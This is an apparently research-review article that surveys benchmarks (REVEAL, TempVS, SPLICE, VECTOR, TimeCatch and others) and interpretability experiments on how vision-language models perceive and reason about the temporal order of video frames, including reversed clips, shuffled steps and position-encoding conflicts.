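Gemini detected changes to the picture almost as often as people did, so it could follow the task and report problems. It missed most of the changes in timing, even though the grader, another language model, gave credit for a vague or partial mention in any of the three replies. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both reported nothing unusual about a reversed clip of water being poured into a cup.

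People did far better on REVEAL than in the study by Hanyu and colleagues, where they missed 39% of reversals. REVEAL's reversed clips show processes that run in only one direction, such as pouring, whereas the earlier study chose its clips almost at random. The two results are compatible, since people often miss a reversal in an arbitrary clip but rarely miss one that breaks an obvious physical rule.

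A second version of the test removes one action from the middle of a video. For example, the researchers might cut the peeling from a clip of someone washing, peeling, chopping and frying a potato. A model that still reports peeling is filling in what it expects. When choosing from several lists of actions, people were right 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%. When writing their own summaries, people avoided describing the missing action 78% of the time and Gemini 38%. The multiple-choice format evidently misses much of the problem, because a model that would invent a step in its own summary can still recognise the correct list.

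### Are reversed videos a fair test?

One objection to these tests is that almost all the footage models encounter in training and in use runs forwards. If one video in a thousand ran backwards, a model that always answered "forward" would be right 99.9% of the time, yet it would score only 50% on a test with equal numbers of forward and reversed videos. People also tend to answer "forward". A model can therefore score low on a direction test and still understand ordinary videos well, and a bias towards "forward" is partly reasonable. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations don't fully reflect the conditions in which people use models.

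Unfamiliar footage might also confuse a model so badly that its answers can't be used to judge its temporal reasoning. Rahman tested this and found that Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 could generally follow reversed events, although with more difficulty. On the 95 reversed clips in TempCompass, the mistakes of six out of seven models matched the original video about twice as often as random errors would. General confusion would have spread the errors more evenly among the options. For example, one reversed time-lapse of a building under construction looks like a demolition, but models answered that the building was "being constructed".

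Many reversed videos look natural. A door that opens in the original closes in the reversal, and both are ordinary events. Most of AoTBench's example caption pairs are of this kind, such as putting something in and taking it out. GPT-4o still chose the wrong caption for three videos in ten.

TimeBlind best answers the objection, because most of its videos show real people doing ordinary things, played forwards. GPT-5 scored 47.4% on videos recorded for the benchmark, 49.3% on videos from the internet and 39.1% on simulated ones. Its scores on ordinary footage were at most three points above its average, so strange input can't explain the failures.

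Another of REVEAL's tests cuts cooking videos into steps and shuffles them, so that each step runs forwards but the recipe makes no sense. It asks for the first action, the last action and the whole sequence. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1% and GPT-5-nano 24.5%. Because each action looks normal, the strangeness of reversed motion cannot explain the models' errors. More than half of their errors in this part of the benchmark, which also included blank videos, were answers that fitted the usual order of a recipe.

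## Putting pictures and clips in order

In most ordering tests, researchers shuffle a sequence and the model has to restore the original order. Some of these tests supply a guide, such as a story that the pictures illustrate. In others, the model must work out the order from the pictures and its knowledge of how such events usually go. With REVEAL's shuffled recipes, the model instead has to report the order it sees.

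### Scoring an order

Five pictures have 120 possible orders, so a random guess is exactly right about 0.8% of the time. Exact match, the strictest score, counts only a completely correct order. An answer that swaps two neighbouring pictures scores zero, as does one that reverses the whole sequence, so researchers often add scores that give partial credit.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Five pictures form ten pairs, and an answer gets each pair either in the right order or in the wrong one:

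τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs.

If an answer has two neighbouring pictures out of five swapped, nine pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Position-wise accuracy is the share of pictures in the right place. The longest common subsequence is the largest set of pictures that appear in the right relative order, even with others in between. The table gives scores for three answers when the correct order is ABCDE.

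| Answer | Exact match | Right positions | Right pairs | Kendall's tau | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE (one swap) | 0 | 60% | 90% | 0.8 | 80% |
| BCDEA (first picture moved to the end) | 0 | 0% | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| EDCBA (reversed) | 0 | 20% | 0% | −1 | 20% |
| Random guessing, on average | 0.8% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 56% |

Position-wise accuracy gives BCDEA a score of zero, although four of its five pictures are in the right relative order. The longest common subsequence is generous, since random guessing averages 56% on five pictures. Some studies also report edit distance, which counts corrections as Ego4D's score does but counts a swap of neighbours as two changes instead of one.

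### TempVS: stories in pictures

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, present TempVS, which has 2,085 picture sequences from cartoons, films and photo albums. Nearly all have five pictures, each with a caption. The team also had GPT-4 reduce each caption to its main event, such as "Fred drove in his car". The benchmark has three tests:

- In event relations, the model sees the pictures in order and judges whether a statement about two or three events is true, such as "Fred drove in his car before he put the groceries on the fence".
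- In sentence ordering, the pictures are in order and the sentences are shuffled. The model chooses the right order of the sentences from five options.
- In picture ordering, the text is in order and the pictures are shuffled, again with five options.

Song and colleagues chose stories in which earlier events don't make later ones easy to guess. They also dropped event-relation and sentence-ordering questions that at least two of three language models could answer without the pictures. A model that makes the same guesses as those language models should therefore score below chance, which may be why Janus-Pro-7B got only 35.1% of the two-event statements right.

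The team tested 38 models. InternVL2.5, an open-weight family, had the best score on every row of the table except the three-event statements, where GPT-4o led. Its 26-billion-parameter version did best on two-event statements, and its 78-billion-parameter version did best on both kinds of ordering.

| Test | Chance | GPT-4o | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-event statements | 50% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 82.5% |
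| Three-event statements | 50% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 81.6% |
| Sentence ordering, short events | 20% | 53.4% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Sentence ordering, full captions | 20% | 61.5% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Picture ordering, short events | 20% | 22.6% | 41.0% | 79.1% |
| Picture ordering, full captions | 20% | 23.0% | 53.8% | 77.9% |

The human scores come from 40 to 60 sequences per row, each judged by three people, so the best model and people are effectively level on sentence ordering. People are well ahead on picture ordering. Sentence ordering may be easier because a model can also use cues in the text, such as whether one sentence follows naturally from another.

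Even the 53.8% is less impressive than it looks because the test is multiple choice. The four wrong options are random orders, and most start with the wrong picture. A model that could identify only the first picture, and guessed among the options that start with it, would score about 68%.

### What goes wrong on TempVS

Song and colleagues also checked whether models could match each event to its picture. If a model can't tell which picture shows Fred driving, a wrong answer about when he drove is weak evidence that it misunderstands time. GPT-4o matched both events correctly for 60.3% of the two-event statements. Its accuracy on those correctly matched statements was 60.1%, hardly better than its overall 58.3%, so finding the events evidently wasn't the main obstacle.

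Matching helped more with ordering, but not for every model. Where InternVL2.5-78B matched all the captions, its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 96.4% on sentence ordering and from 53.8% to 69.7% on picture ordering. GPT-4o stayed at 23.5% on picture ordering. This is surprising, because the text gives the correct order, and a model that knows which picture belongs to each caption only has to copy it. But each matching question covers only one event, and a model may make mistakes when it has to match five at once.

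On event relations, models preferred to answer "true". The table averages the results of the five best models on two-event statements.

| Wording | True statements right | False statements right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A before B" | 67.8% | 59.7% | 63.8% |
| "A. Then, B" | 71.5% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| "B after A" | 67.2% | 52.0% | 59.6% |
| "B. Earlier, A" | 74.8% | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| "A. B." (no time word) | 72.9% | 34.4% | 53.6% |

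The preference varies by model. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B accepted almost every three-event statement worded with "later" and "finally", scoring 100% on the true ones and 0.1% on the false ones. GPT-4o leaned towards rejecting statements worded with "before", and judged 53.3% of the true ones and 73.4% of the false ones correctly.

"Before" and "then" were easier than "after" and "earlier". A true statement using "before" or "then" mentions events in the order they happened, while "B after A" reverses them. Song and colleagues point out that people also find stories easier to follow when events are told in the order they happened. The last row is a less convincing test, because its false version only lists, in reverse order, two things that did happen. A reader who doesn't take the order of the sentences as a claim about time could fairly call it true.

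Accuracy rose with the distance between the two events, from an average of 54.3% for neighbouring pictures to 58.7% for pictures four places apart. Pictures further apart usually look more different, and models may have trouble telling similar neighbours apart.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped far more with ordering than with event relations. GPT-4o improved from 61.5% to 81.4% on sentence ordering and from 23.0% to 33.8% on picture ordering. On two-event statements it improved only from 58.3% to 60.4%, and on three-event statements it dropped a point. InternVL2.5-78B showed the same pattern. Writing out what each picture shows gives a model a list to sort, whereas a two-event statement requires little sorting.

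### SPLICE: clips of instructional videos

TempVS gives the model a text that fixes the order, but in SPLICE the model has to order shuffled clips without one. For *Can you SPLICE it together?* (2025), Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues cut 3,381 instructional videos into two to seven clips each, one for each step of a task such as making orange juice or replacing a printer cartridge. Four of the researchers ordered the clips without seeing the original videos. The team started with 3,600 videos and dropped those that two people independently judged impossible to order, such as one of continuous chest compressions cut into several clips.

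Models saw the video clips, short written descriptions of the steps, or both. The table gives exact-match scores.

| | Video only | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21.1% | 21.1% | – |
| People | 84.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.1% | 69.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.0% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 29.9% | 57.1% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 22.6% | 42.6% | 42.1% |

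Guessing scores 21.1%, which is high because 1,020 of the videos have only two clips. LLaVA-OneVision scored barely higher than that with video alone. Qwen2-VL did no better with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion (30.9%), although the larger version gained much more from text. Ballout and colleagues note that the two versions share a vision encoder.

The descriptions average fewer than five words, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with them as with the video. A language model can put "cut the oranges", "squeeze the juice" and "pour it into a glass" in order without seeing the video. The text didn't help people, presumably because they could already see what was happening. A SPLICE score therefore depends on both seeing and knowing how tasks go, and the text-only column shows roughly how well a model can do with that knowledge alone.

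Models did badly on tasks that leave things looking much as they did at the start. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly ordered 68.4% of the videos about making something but only 32.1% of those about changing or replacing something, while people scored about 85% on both. When someone replaces a printer cartridge, for example, the printer door is closed in both the first and last clips. Among electrical-appliance videos of this kind with at least four clips, Gemini placed the first and last clips next to each other 57.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for people. Ballout and colleagues' chance figure of 27.3% is too low, because two given clips are neighbours in half of all random orders of four clips, and in 29% even with seven clips. The comparison with people still suggests that the model was grouping clips that look alike.

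Ballout and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of better causal than contextual reasoning. A simpler explanation is that materials change visibly as something is made. Flour becomes dough and dough becomes bread, so each clip shows how far the work has got.

### VECTOR: clips with no usual order

Models can also stick to the usual order of events when the video contradicts it. *What Happens When* tested three models on two sets of instructional videos with three to six events each. The models had to put written descriptions of the events in order, first for the original video and then for a version with its events rearranged. On one set, GPT-4o ordered 40.8% of the original videos exactly right but only 2.1% of the rearranged ones.

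The researchers then looked at videos that a model ordered correctly at first and wrongly after the rearrangement. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer both times for 78% to 93% of these videos. In one, a person arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles and looks at the ashes. GPT-4o gave that order even when the video began with the ashes.

VECTOR, a benchmark from the same paper, uses videos whose actions have no usual order. The researchers made them by joining unrelated clips of single actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, into videos that average 64 seconds. In the main task, the model picks the actions it saw from a list of 20 and writes them in order. Each video contains four or eight actions. The researchers first checked that models could recognise an action in a single clip, and accuracy averaged about 90%.

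The table gives exact-match scores for both lengths. For sequences of eight actions, it also gives the share of actions the model named at all, and the longest common subsequence as a share of the true sequence. MECoT is the researchers' own model, a version of LLaVA-OneVision that they trained on detailed descriptions of joined clips. It describes the video before it answers.

| | Four actions, exact | Eight actions, exact | Eight actions, named | Eight actions, in the right relative order |
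|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 51.7% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0% | 59.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| MECoT | 41.7% | 4.3% | 81.2% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.0% | 0.3% | 79.6% | 57.9% |

The researchers present the fall in scores from four actions to eight as a sign that even the best models struggle with longer sequences. The last two columns suggest another reason for the drop in GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores. Nearly every action that GPT-4o named was in the right relative order, and its errors were mostly actions that it missed or misnamed. If it named each action correctly 92.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right in 53% of the videos even if it made no ordering mistakes, which is close to its actual score of 51.7%. LLaVA-OneVision did have trouble with order. It named four actions in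 five but put many of them in the wrong place.

When GPT-4o listed eight actions in order, it put 87.0% of them in the right position, but when asked for the position of one named action, it was right only 46.0% of the time. MECoT, which writes a description before answering, scored 71.3% on the same questions. GPT-4o could apparently have answered many of them by listing the actions and counting.

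Other questions ask the model to find the clip that breaks a repeating pattern, such as someone eating ice cream in a video that alternates between swimming and spaghetti. People scored 80% to 95%, while GPT-4o and Gemini scored 11% to 22%, and guessing would score 10% to 14%. The human scores are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per task, so a human score of 85% could easily be ten points off.

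MECoT, which trains a model and has it describe the video before answering, raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on four actions by 19 points, about 12 of them from the training alone. The gains hardly carried over to other tests, with the model's TVBench score rising from 45.3% to 45.4% and its TempCompass score from 64.1% to 66.5%. The training videos were joined clips like those in the four-action test, so the model may have learned to handle that format more than to follow events in general.

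*What Happens When* also gives results by benchmark for the shuffling test mentioned earlier, in which two versions of LLaVA-OneVision kept most of their accuracy. The published table covers eight of the nine older benchmarks. With shuffled frames, the 7-billion-parameter version kept 99% of its accuracy on MVBench and EgoSchema, 97% on TemporalBench and MLVU, 86% on TempCompass and 84% on TVBench. It did slightly better on LongVideoBench than it had with the frames in order.

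These ratios make models look less sensitive to order than they are, because they include the points a model would get by guessing. On TVBench, random guessing scores 33.3%. If shuffling lowered the model's score from 45.3% to about 38% (84% of the original), the model lost roughly three fifths of its lead over guessing. MVBench has a lower chance level and a higher score, so the 99% there does mean shuffling hardly mattered.

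### Newer models on shuffled panels and shots

The models in these three studies date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still make many mistakes on similar tasks. *Order Matters* (2026) tests whether models can restore the order of shuffled panels in Chinese memes. On 868 memes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Open-weight models did much worse, with 27.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and 6.1% for InternVL3.5-8B. In two versions of the test, Gemini scored 90.5% and 94.8% when the panels were already in the right order, compared with 73.0% and 71.3% when they were shuffled. Repeating the displayed order gives the right answer only when the panels are already in order.

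*HAVEN* (2026) shuffles the shots of a video. GPT-5.2 did best, and its score more than doubled when it also received a document describing the video. In a control, GPT-5.4 received a written description of each shot instead of the frames and did substantially worse than every model that saw the frames. On SPLICE, short descriptions were as useful to Gemini as the video. The steps of a recipe have a natural order that a description preserves, but two shots of a conversation may differ only in details that a description leaves out.

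A model that can use tools can gather more evidence about the order of clips. *AgenticVBench* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that put nine shuffled clips of a short film in perfect order, although the clips lasted only 0.6 to 2 seconds each. There are 362,880 possible orders, so the agent is very unlikely to have succeeded by chance. It made a grid of frames, transcribed the sound and extracted the subtitles, using 67 tool calls in 23 minutes at a cost of about $1.38. This is a single success, and much of the evidence came from speech and text.

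All these tests assume that the order can be worked out. *EvOrderBench* also includes frames that don't show which of two actions came first. Feng and colleagues found that open-weight models declined to give an order mainly when the frames showed neither action. When one or both were visible, most models gave an order.

### TimeCatch: finding two swapped frames

A model can detect that a sequence is out of order without having to restore the correct order. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, test this detection with TimeCatch. They take four to eight frames from a video, swap two neighbouring frames in some of the sequences, and ask the model whether any were swapped. In a second task, every sequence contains a swap, and the model has to identify the two frames. As a control, they replace one frame with random noise and ask the same kinds of question. The videos include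 computer-generated collisions, driving scenes and competitive diving.

Five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 45.3% and 57.4% at detecting swaps, where chance is 50%. People detected swaps in 75.0% to 91.7% of sequences, depending on the dataset. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected noise frames, the control task, 93.3% to 99.6% of the time. This shows that it could examine the sequence and answer in the required format. The control is easier than the swap task, as Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge, because a frame of noise is far more conspicuous than two ordinary frames in the wrong order.

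The published chance level of 4.3% makes the models' scores for locating the swap look better than they are. It assumes that a guesser picks any two frames, but the prompt specifies that the swapped frames are neighbours. Eight frames have seven neighbouring pairs, so a guess among them is right 14% of the time. On one set of collisions, four of the five models scored 13.1% to 15.4%, about what guessing would give. Qwen3-VL did better, at 25.6%, but it often answered that the second pair was swapped, wherever the swap really was.

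Hradil and Sánchez Villegas found that rewording the prompt or adding more frames made little difference, and that larger versions of Qwen3-VL did somewhat better. Removing the written scene description that accompanied each sequence raised Qwen3-VL's detection score on diving by 17.2 points, to 74.6%, close to the lowest human score. The same change raised the score by 7 points on one set of collisions and lowered it by 1 point on driving. Qwen3-VL's near-chance result on diving was therefore partly due to the distracting description.

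Training had the largest effect. After learning to detect swaps in one set of collision videos, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved from 49.6% to 96.5% on sequences it had not seen. Without further training, it improved from 44.1% to 68.1% on diving and from 50.5% to 63.6% on the other set of collisions, but only from 50.0% to 52.7% on driving. Models of this kind can evidently learn to notice swaps, although the skill transfers unevenly to other videos.

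### Models as judges of order

Developers use vision-language models to grade generated picture stories and videos, and a grader that can't detect a wrong order will approve it. *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the meme benchmark, tested two 7-billion-parameter models as judges. Each judge either rated a single sequence from 1 to 5 or chose the better of two, such as the steps for frying an egg and the same steps with two swapped.

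After training on such pairs, the better judge chose correctly in 82% of cases when the flawed sequence contained a picture from another recipe, but in only 62% when its steps were in the wrong order. Chance is 50%. Judges also favoured whichever sequence came first, by up to 15%. The paper's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, make these results look worse than they are. They appear to average over three possible answers, including "unknown", which is never correct, so a perfect judge would score only 0.67.

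Ianaro and colleagues conclude that judges seem competent when they rate one sequence at a time, but that their performance collapses when they compare two. The single-sequence ratings are weak evidence of competence, because they correlated with human ratings at 0.28 to 0.46, and people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.34. Ianaro and colleagues also note that judges gave similarly high scores to coherent and shuffled sequences, so the judges did not detect the order when rating one sequence at a time either.

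They blame the models' design, in particular that each token can draw only on earlier ones, and report that the larger Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B fail in the same ways. Their experiments measure the judges' answers and don't test this explanation directly. TimeCatch is evidence against the strongest version of it, since a small model of the same general design learned to spot swapped frames.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the same facts in three formats and found that comparing was easier than judging single claims. Their model was right 64% of the time when asked which of two events came first, and 62% when choosing between two claims with opposite orders. When it judged each claim separately, it could hardly tell true from false (52%). In all three formats, it distinguished events that happened from events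 that didn't more than 90% of the time.

To see why, Choi and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" for each claim. For each true claim and its reversed version, they calculated the midpoint of the two scores and the gap between them. Suppose the true and reversed claims score 3.0 and 2.6 for one video, and −1.0 and −1.4 for another. The true claim scores higher both times. But if every positive score counts as a "yes", the model answers "yes" to both claims about the first video and "no" to both about the second, so half its answers are wrong.

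In the real data, the midpoint varied about twice as much as the gap. Removing the midpoint raised the probability that a true claim outscored a false one from 0.54 to 0.69. The midpoint explains only part of the failure, because the gap was often small or in the wrong direction. In TempVS's event-relation tests, models also judge one statement at a time, and a high midpoint would produce the preference for "true" that Song and colleagues observed.

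Choi and colleagues then trained models on comparisons built from the models' own descriptions. A model describes three segments of a video, and software combines the descriptions into one claim with the events in the right order and others with two events swapped. The training widens the gap between the right claim and the wrong ones, and a penalty discourages the model from accepting events that didn't happen. This improved judgments of order in several models, including on TempCompass and Vinoground. The original model's internal states already contained some information about order. A linear probe on them separated right from wrong orders more reliably than the model's own verdicts did, and it did much worse when the researchers shuffled or removed the frames.

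## Experiments that change frame positions inside the model

The pictures, the written timestamps and the position encodings all carry the order of a video's frames. In an ordinary video all three give the same order, so a model can answer correctly from any one of them, and its accuracy can't show which it used.

With an open-weight model, researchers can change the frames' position numbers without changing the images. Rahman did this with seven models from three families, Qwen3-VL, Molmo2 and PerceptionLM, on questions from TempCompass and TVBench. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT or Gemini, because OpenAI's and Google's own software assigns the numbers.

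### Pink to blue, or blue to pink

In one of Rahman's examples, a background changes from pink to blue. The table shows two reversed versions of such a video, simplified to four frames.

| Place in the input | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Blue | Bluish purple | Pinkish purple | Pink |
| Position number, ordinary reversal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position number, conflict version | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

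In the ordinary reversal, the software numbers the frames as they arrive, so the arrival order and the numbers both imply a change from blue to pink. In the conflict version, each frame keeps its number from the original video. The blue frame still arrives first, but a model that sorts the frames by number gets pink first. Given the conflict version, Qwen3-VL answered "changing from blue to pink" and Molmo2 answered "changing from pink to blue".

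Neither answer is wrong, because the input contradicts itself. Rahman therefore scored every answer twice, once against the event in the original video and once against the reversed event. Scoring against the original alone would not distinguish a model that follows the reversed pictures from one disrupted by the unusual input, because accuracy falls in both cases.

Double scoring only works for questions whose answers change predictably when the video runs backwards. TVBench's moving-direction questions are suitable because the opposite direction is always one of the four options. The table gives results for 232 of these questions, where chance accuracy is 25%.

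| Model | Original video: original direction | Ordinary reversal: reversed direction | Conflict: reversed direction | Conflict: original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47% | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 70% | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 69% | 60% | 8% | 67% |

The ordinary reversal shows that Molmo2 can follow a reversed video. The conflict version differs only in its position numbers, and that change was enough to switch Molmo2's answers back to the original direction. Qwen3-VL's answers mostly still matched the direction in which the pictures moved. On 184 two-option questions about scene changes in the conflict version, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the reversed answer to 69%, while Molmo2-8B gave the original answer to 85%.

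Qwen3-VL did better on the reversed videos than on the originals. Rahman attributes this to the clips, which are simulations of objects that enter the scene and slow down. In some clips most of the movement comes early, and Qwen3-VL-8B seems to judge direction from the late frames. Its accuracy on the original videos was 46% when less than half of the movement came in the first half of the clip and 9% when at least 70% did, although that last group had only 11 clips. Reversing a clip moves the early motion to the end, so the 65% should be compared with the 79% on ordinary reversals. By that comparison, the conflicting numbers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 14 points.

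The written timestamps could also explain Qwen3-VL's answers. In both reversed versions they increased in the order the frames arrived, so they also implied the reversed event. When Rahman moved the timestamps with the frames, so that the first frame carried the latest time, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the reversed direction for 80% of the videos. For the 4B version, this share fell from 63% to 43%, so the smaller model seems to use the timestamps here.

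The results are less consistent on TempCompass questions about how an object changes, such as the colour example. In the conflict version, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the original answer 55% of the time and the reversed one 41%. Rahman points out that a single frame is enough to answer many of these questions, and reversing a video doesn't change what any one frame shows. On the 76 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the full video but not from one frame, it gave the reversed answer 24 points more often than the original. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the difference on such questions was 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Molmo2-8B gave the original answer to nearly all of them.

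### What the usual controls miss

The two 8-billion-parameter models give similar results on the usual measures. On TempCompass, seeing the full video instead of a single frame raised Molmo2's score by 20 points and Qwen3-VL's by 23. Shuffling the frames lowered their scores by similar amounts. The models differed only when Rahman separated the frames from their numbers.

| Input | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
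|---|---|---|
| Full video | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| One frame, repeated | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Frames shuffled, numbers in order of arrival | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| Frames in order, numbers shuffled | 58.0% | 70.8% |
| Frames shuffled, each with its original number | 71.6% | 62.8% |

Shuffling only the position numbers lowered Molmo2's performance almost as much as shuffling the frames, and giving shuffled frames their original numbers recovered nearly all of the loss. Qwen3-VL's performance fell little when only the numbers were wrong, and giving shuffled frames their original numbers recovered less than a third of the loss from shuffling. Restoring the timestamps as well didn't improve it further (62.7%).

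The gains by question type are also nearly the same in both families, averaged over three sizes of Molmo2 and two of Qwen3-VL.

| Question type | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How an object changes | 46 points | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
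| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

### The forward prior

Models might also give the original answer in the conflict version because of a forward prior, a bias towards answers in which events run in the usual direction. Rahman measured this bias on TempCompass's 95 reversed clips, presented to the models as ordinary videos whose pictures, timestamps and numbers all agreed.

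Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 79% on questions about the original clips, but 57% and 56% on the reversed clips. In six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers on reversed clips matched the forward video, compared with about 37% if the models had chosen wrong options at random. For PerceptionLM-1B, the weakest model, the figure was 31%.

The prior exists but is too weak to explain Molmo2's answers. It produced forward answers to about 30% of the questions on ordinary reversed clips, while Molmo2-8B gave the forward answer to 97% of the questions about change in the conflict version. The prior is also about equally strong in Qwen3-VL, which behaves differently. PerceptionLM-1B showed no forward prior but still gave the original answer 72% of the time under conflict, so the numbers must have influenced it.

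### Causal attention and the Molmo2 exception

The reversal with original numbers comes from an earlier paper. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on TempCompass and measured how much each change lowered the model's probability of the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing only the position numbers lowered it by 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the question format. Reversing the frames while each kept its number lowered it by 8.2 to 15.5 points.

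Shi and colleagues conclude that information about frame order comes mainly from causal attention, in which each token can draw information only from tokens before it in the input. If the pink frame arrives first, the blue frame's tokens can take in information about the pink frame, but not the other way round. The result therefore depends on the order of arrival even if the position numbers are useless.

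To trace the route, the team blocked some of these connections, five layers at a time. Preventing frames from drawing on earlier frames did the most harm around layer 10, and preventing the question from drawing on the frames did the most harm around layer 15. When the question could draw on only one of the four frame groups, multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than 2 points if that group was the last and by more than 8 if it was the first. This is what one would expect if each frame adds to the information passed on by earlier frames. Deleting all the frame tokens from layer 20 onwards left multiple-choice accuracy at 66.6%, against 66.5% before, because the question's tokens already held the information the model would use.

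This is good evidence about the models the team tested, and Qwen3-VL, which also uses causal attention, fits the account. However, the 15-point drop could reflect either confusion or accurate perception, because a model that correctly reports the reversed event also gives less probability to the original answer. Rahman's double scoring removes this ambiguity.

The account doesn't hold for every model. In Molmo2, vision tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the order in which frames are listed makes almost no difference to the computation, and mainly the frames' numbers mark one as earlier than another. The conflict version is therefore almost the same input for Molmo2 as the original video, since it lists the same frames with the same numbers in reverse order. Its forward answers follow almost directly from this design.

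Causal attention alone doesn't explain the results either. PerceptionLM uses causal attention like Qwen3-VL but numbers its tokens with one running count, as Molmo2 does. In the conflict version, it gave the original answer to 71% or 72% of questions about change, depending on model size, and the reversed answer to 19% or 22%. The numbering scheme and the type of attention may both contribute, but the model families also differ in their training, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters.

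### Where the order becomes readable

Rahman also tested whether the models represent frame order internally, using linear probes that predict a frame's number from the average of its tokens at a given layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, the probe was right 27% of the time on the input to layer 3, 47% at layer 8 and 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% by chance. In Molmo2-8B, accuracy rose from 5% at the first layer to 46% at layer 20, compared with 4% by chance.

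Frame order is understandably hard to read in the early layers, because these models don't store the position number in the token. Each layer applies it during attention, so the order can become readable only as tokens exchange information. When Rahman reversed the numbers and left the frames in order, the probe for Qwen3-VL-4B reached only 18% at layer 20. When the frames were shuffled instead, the probe could still read a frame's place in the input 80% of the time but almost never recovered its original place, so it was reading input position rather than the order of events.

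The model also doesn't depend entirely on this label. With reversed numbers, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on TempCompass fell only from 70.3% to 65.5%, although the probe had almost failed. The model must have had another way to determine the order, or the information was in a form that this probe couldn't read.

Rahman used activation patching to test where the damage occurs, saving the model's internal states from a run on an intact video and copying them into a run on a damaged one. Copying clean states into the first layer completely repaired a shuffle in Molmo2 and PerceptionLM, but this amounts to undoing the shuffle, since all the visual information enters there. Qwen3-VL receives more visual information in the next two layers, and copying into all three repaired it. The test with reversed numbers is more informative. Giving Qwen3-VL a clean state at layer 3 didn't help. The 4B version stayed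 at 65.5% and the 8B version went from 67.5% to 68.0%, compared with 73.7% undamaged. The harm must therefore arise in later layers, where the wrong numbers still applied.

### How far the conflict test reaches

All seven models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Rahman notes that the balance could shift in larger ones. Both benchmarks use short videos. No real recording pairs reversed frames with forward numbers, so the test doesn't estimate how often a model fails in normal use. The evidence that models read frame order from the numbers also depends heavily on Molmo2, the only one of the three families with attention in both directions.

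The test only works on a model that can follow reversed video. On TVBench's two-option Action Sequence questions, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the reversed answer only 55% of the time on ordinary reversals, so its 51% under conflict doesn't show which cue it uses for frame order. Within these limits, the finding matters when choosing a model, because misnumbering the frames would harm Molmo2 far more than Qwen3-VL, while feeding in correctly numbered frames in the wrong order would harm Qwen3-VL far more.

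### Whether the vision encoder registers reversal

A language model can tell from the pictures whether a clip runs forward or backward only if the vision encoder's output differs between the clip and its reversal. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* tested this by freezing several encoders and training a small classifier on their output to label clips as forward or backward. The test clips came from Matta and colleagues, and people score 89.2% on them.

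| Encoder | How it handles frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | Mostly one at a time | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | Mostly one at a time | 50.7% |
| DINOv2 | One at a time | 50.0% |
| V-JEPA, large | Together | 85.0% |
| V-JEPA, huge | Together | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with text | Together | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with text | Together | 49.5% |

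Sethuraman and colleagues found information about direction in the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas the scores near 50% suggest that Qwen's encoders hold none. Their probe could tell forward from reversed clips at the encoder, but its accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. They interpret this as evidence that the model registers the direction and its expectations then override it. Their probes used different inputs for the encoder and the language model, so the decline within the language model is firmer evidence than any comparison between the two parts.

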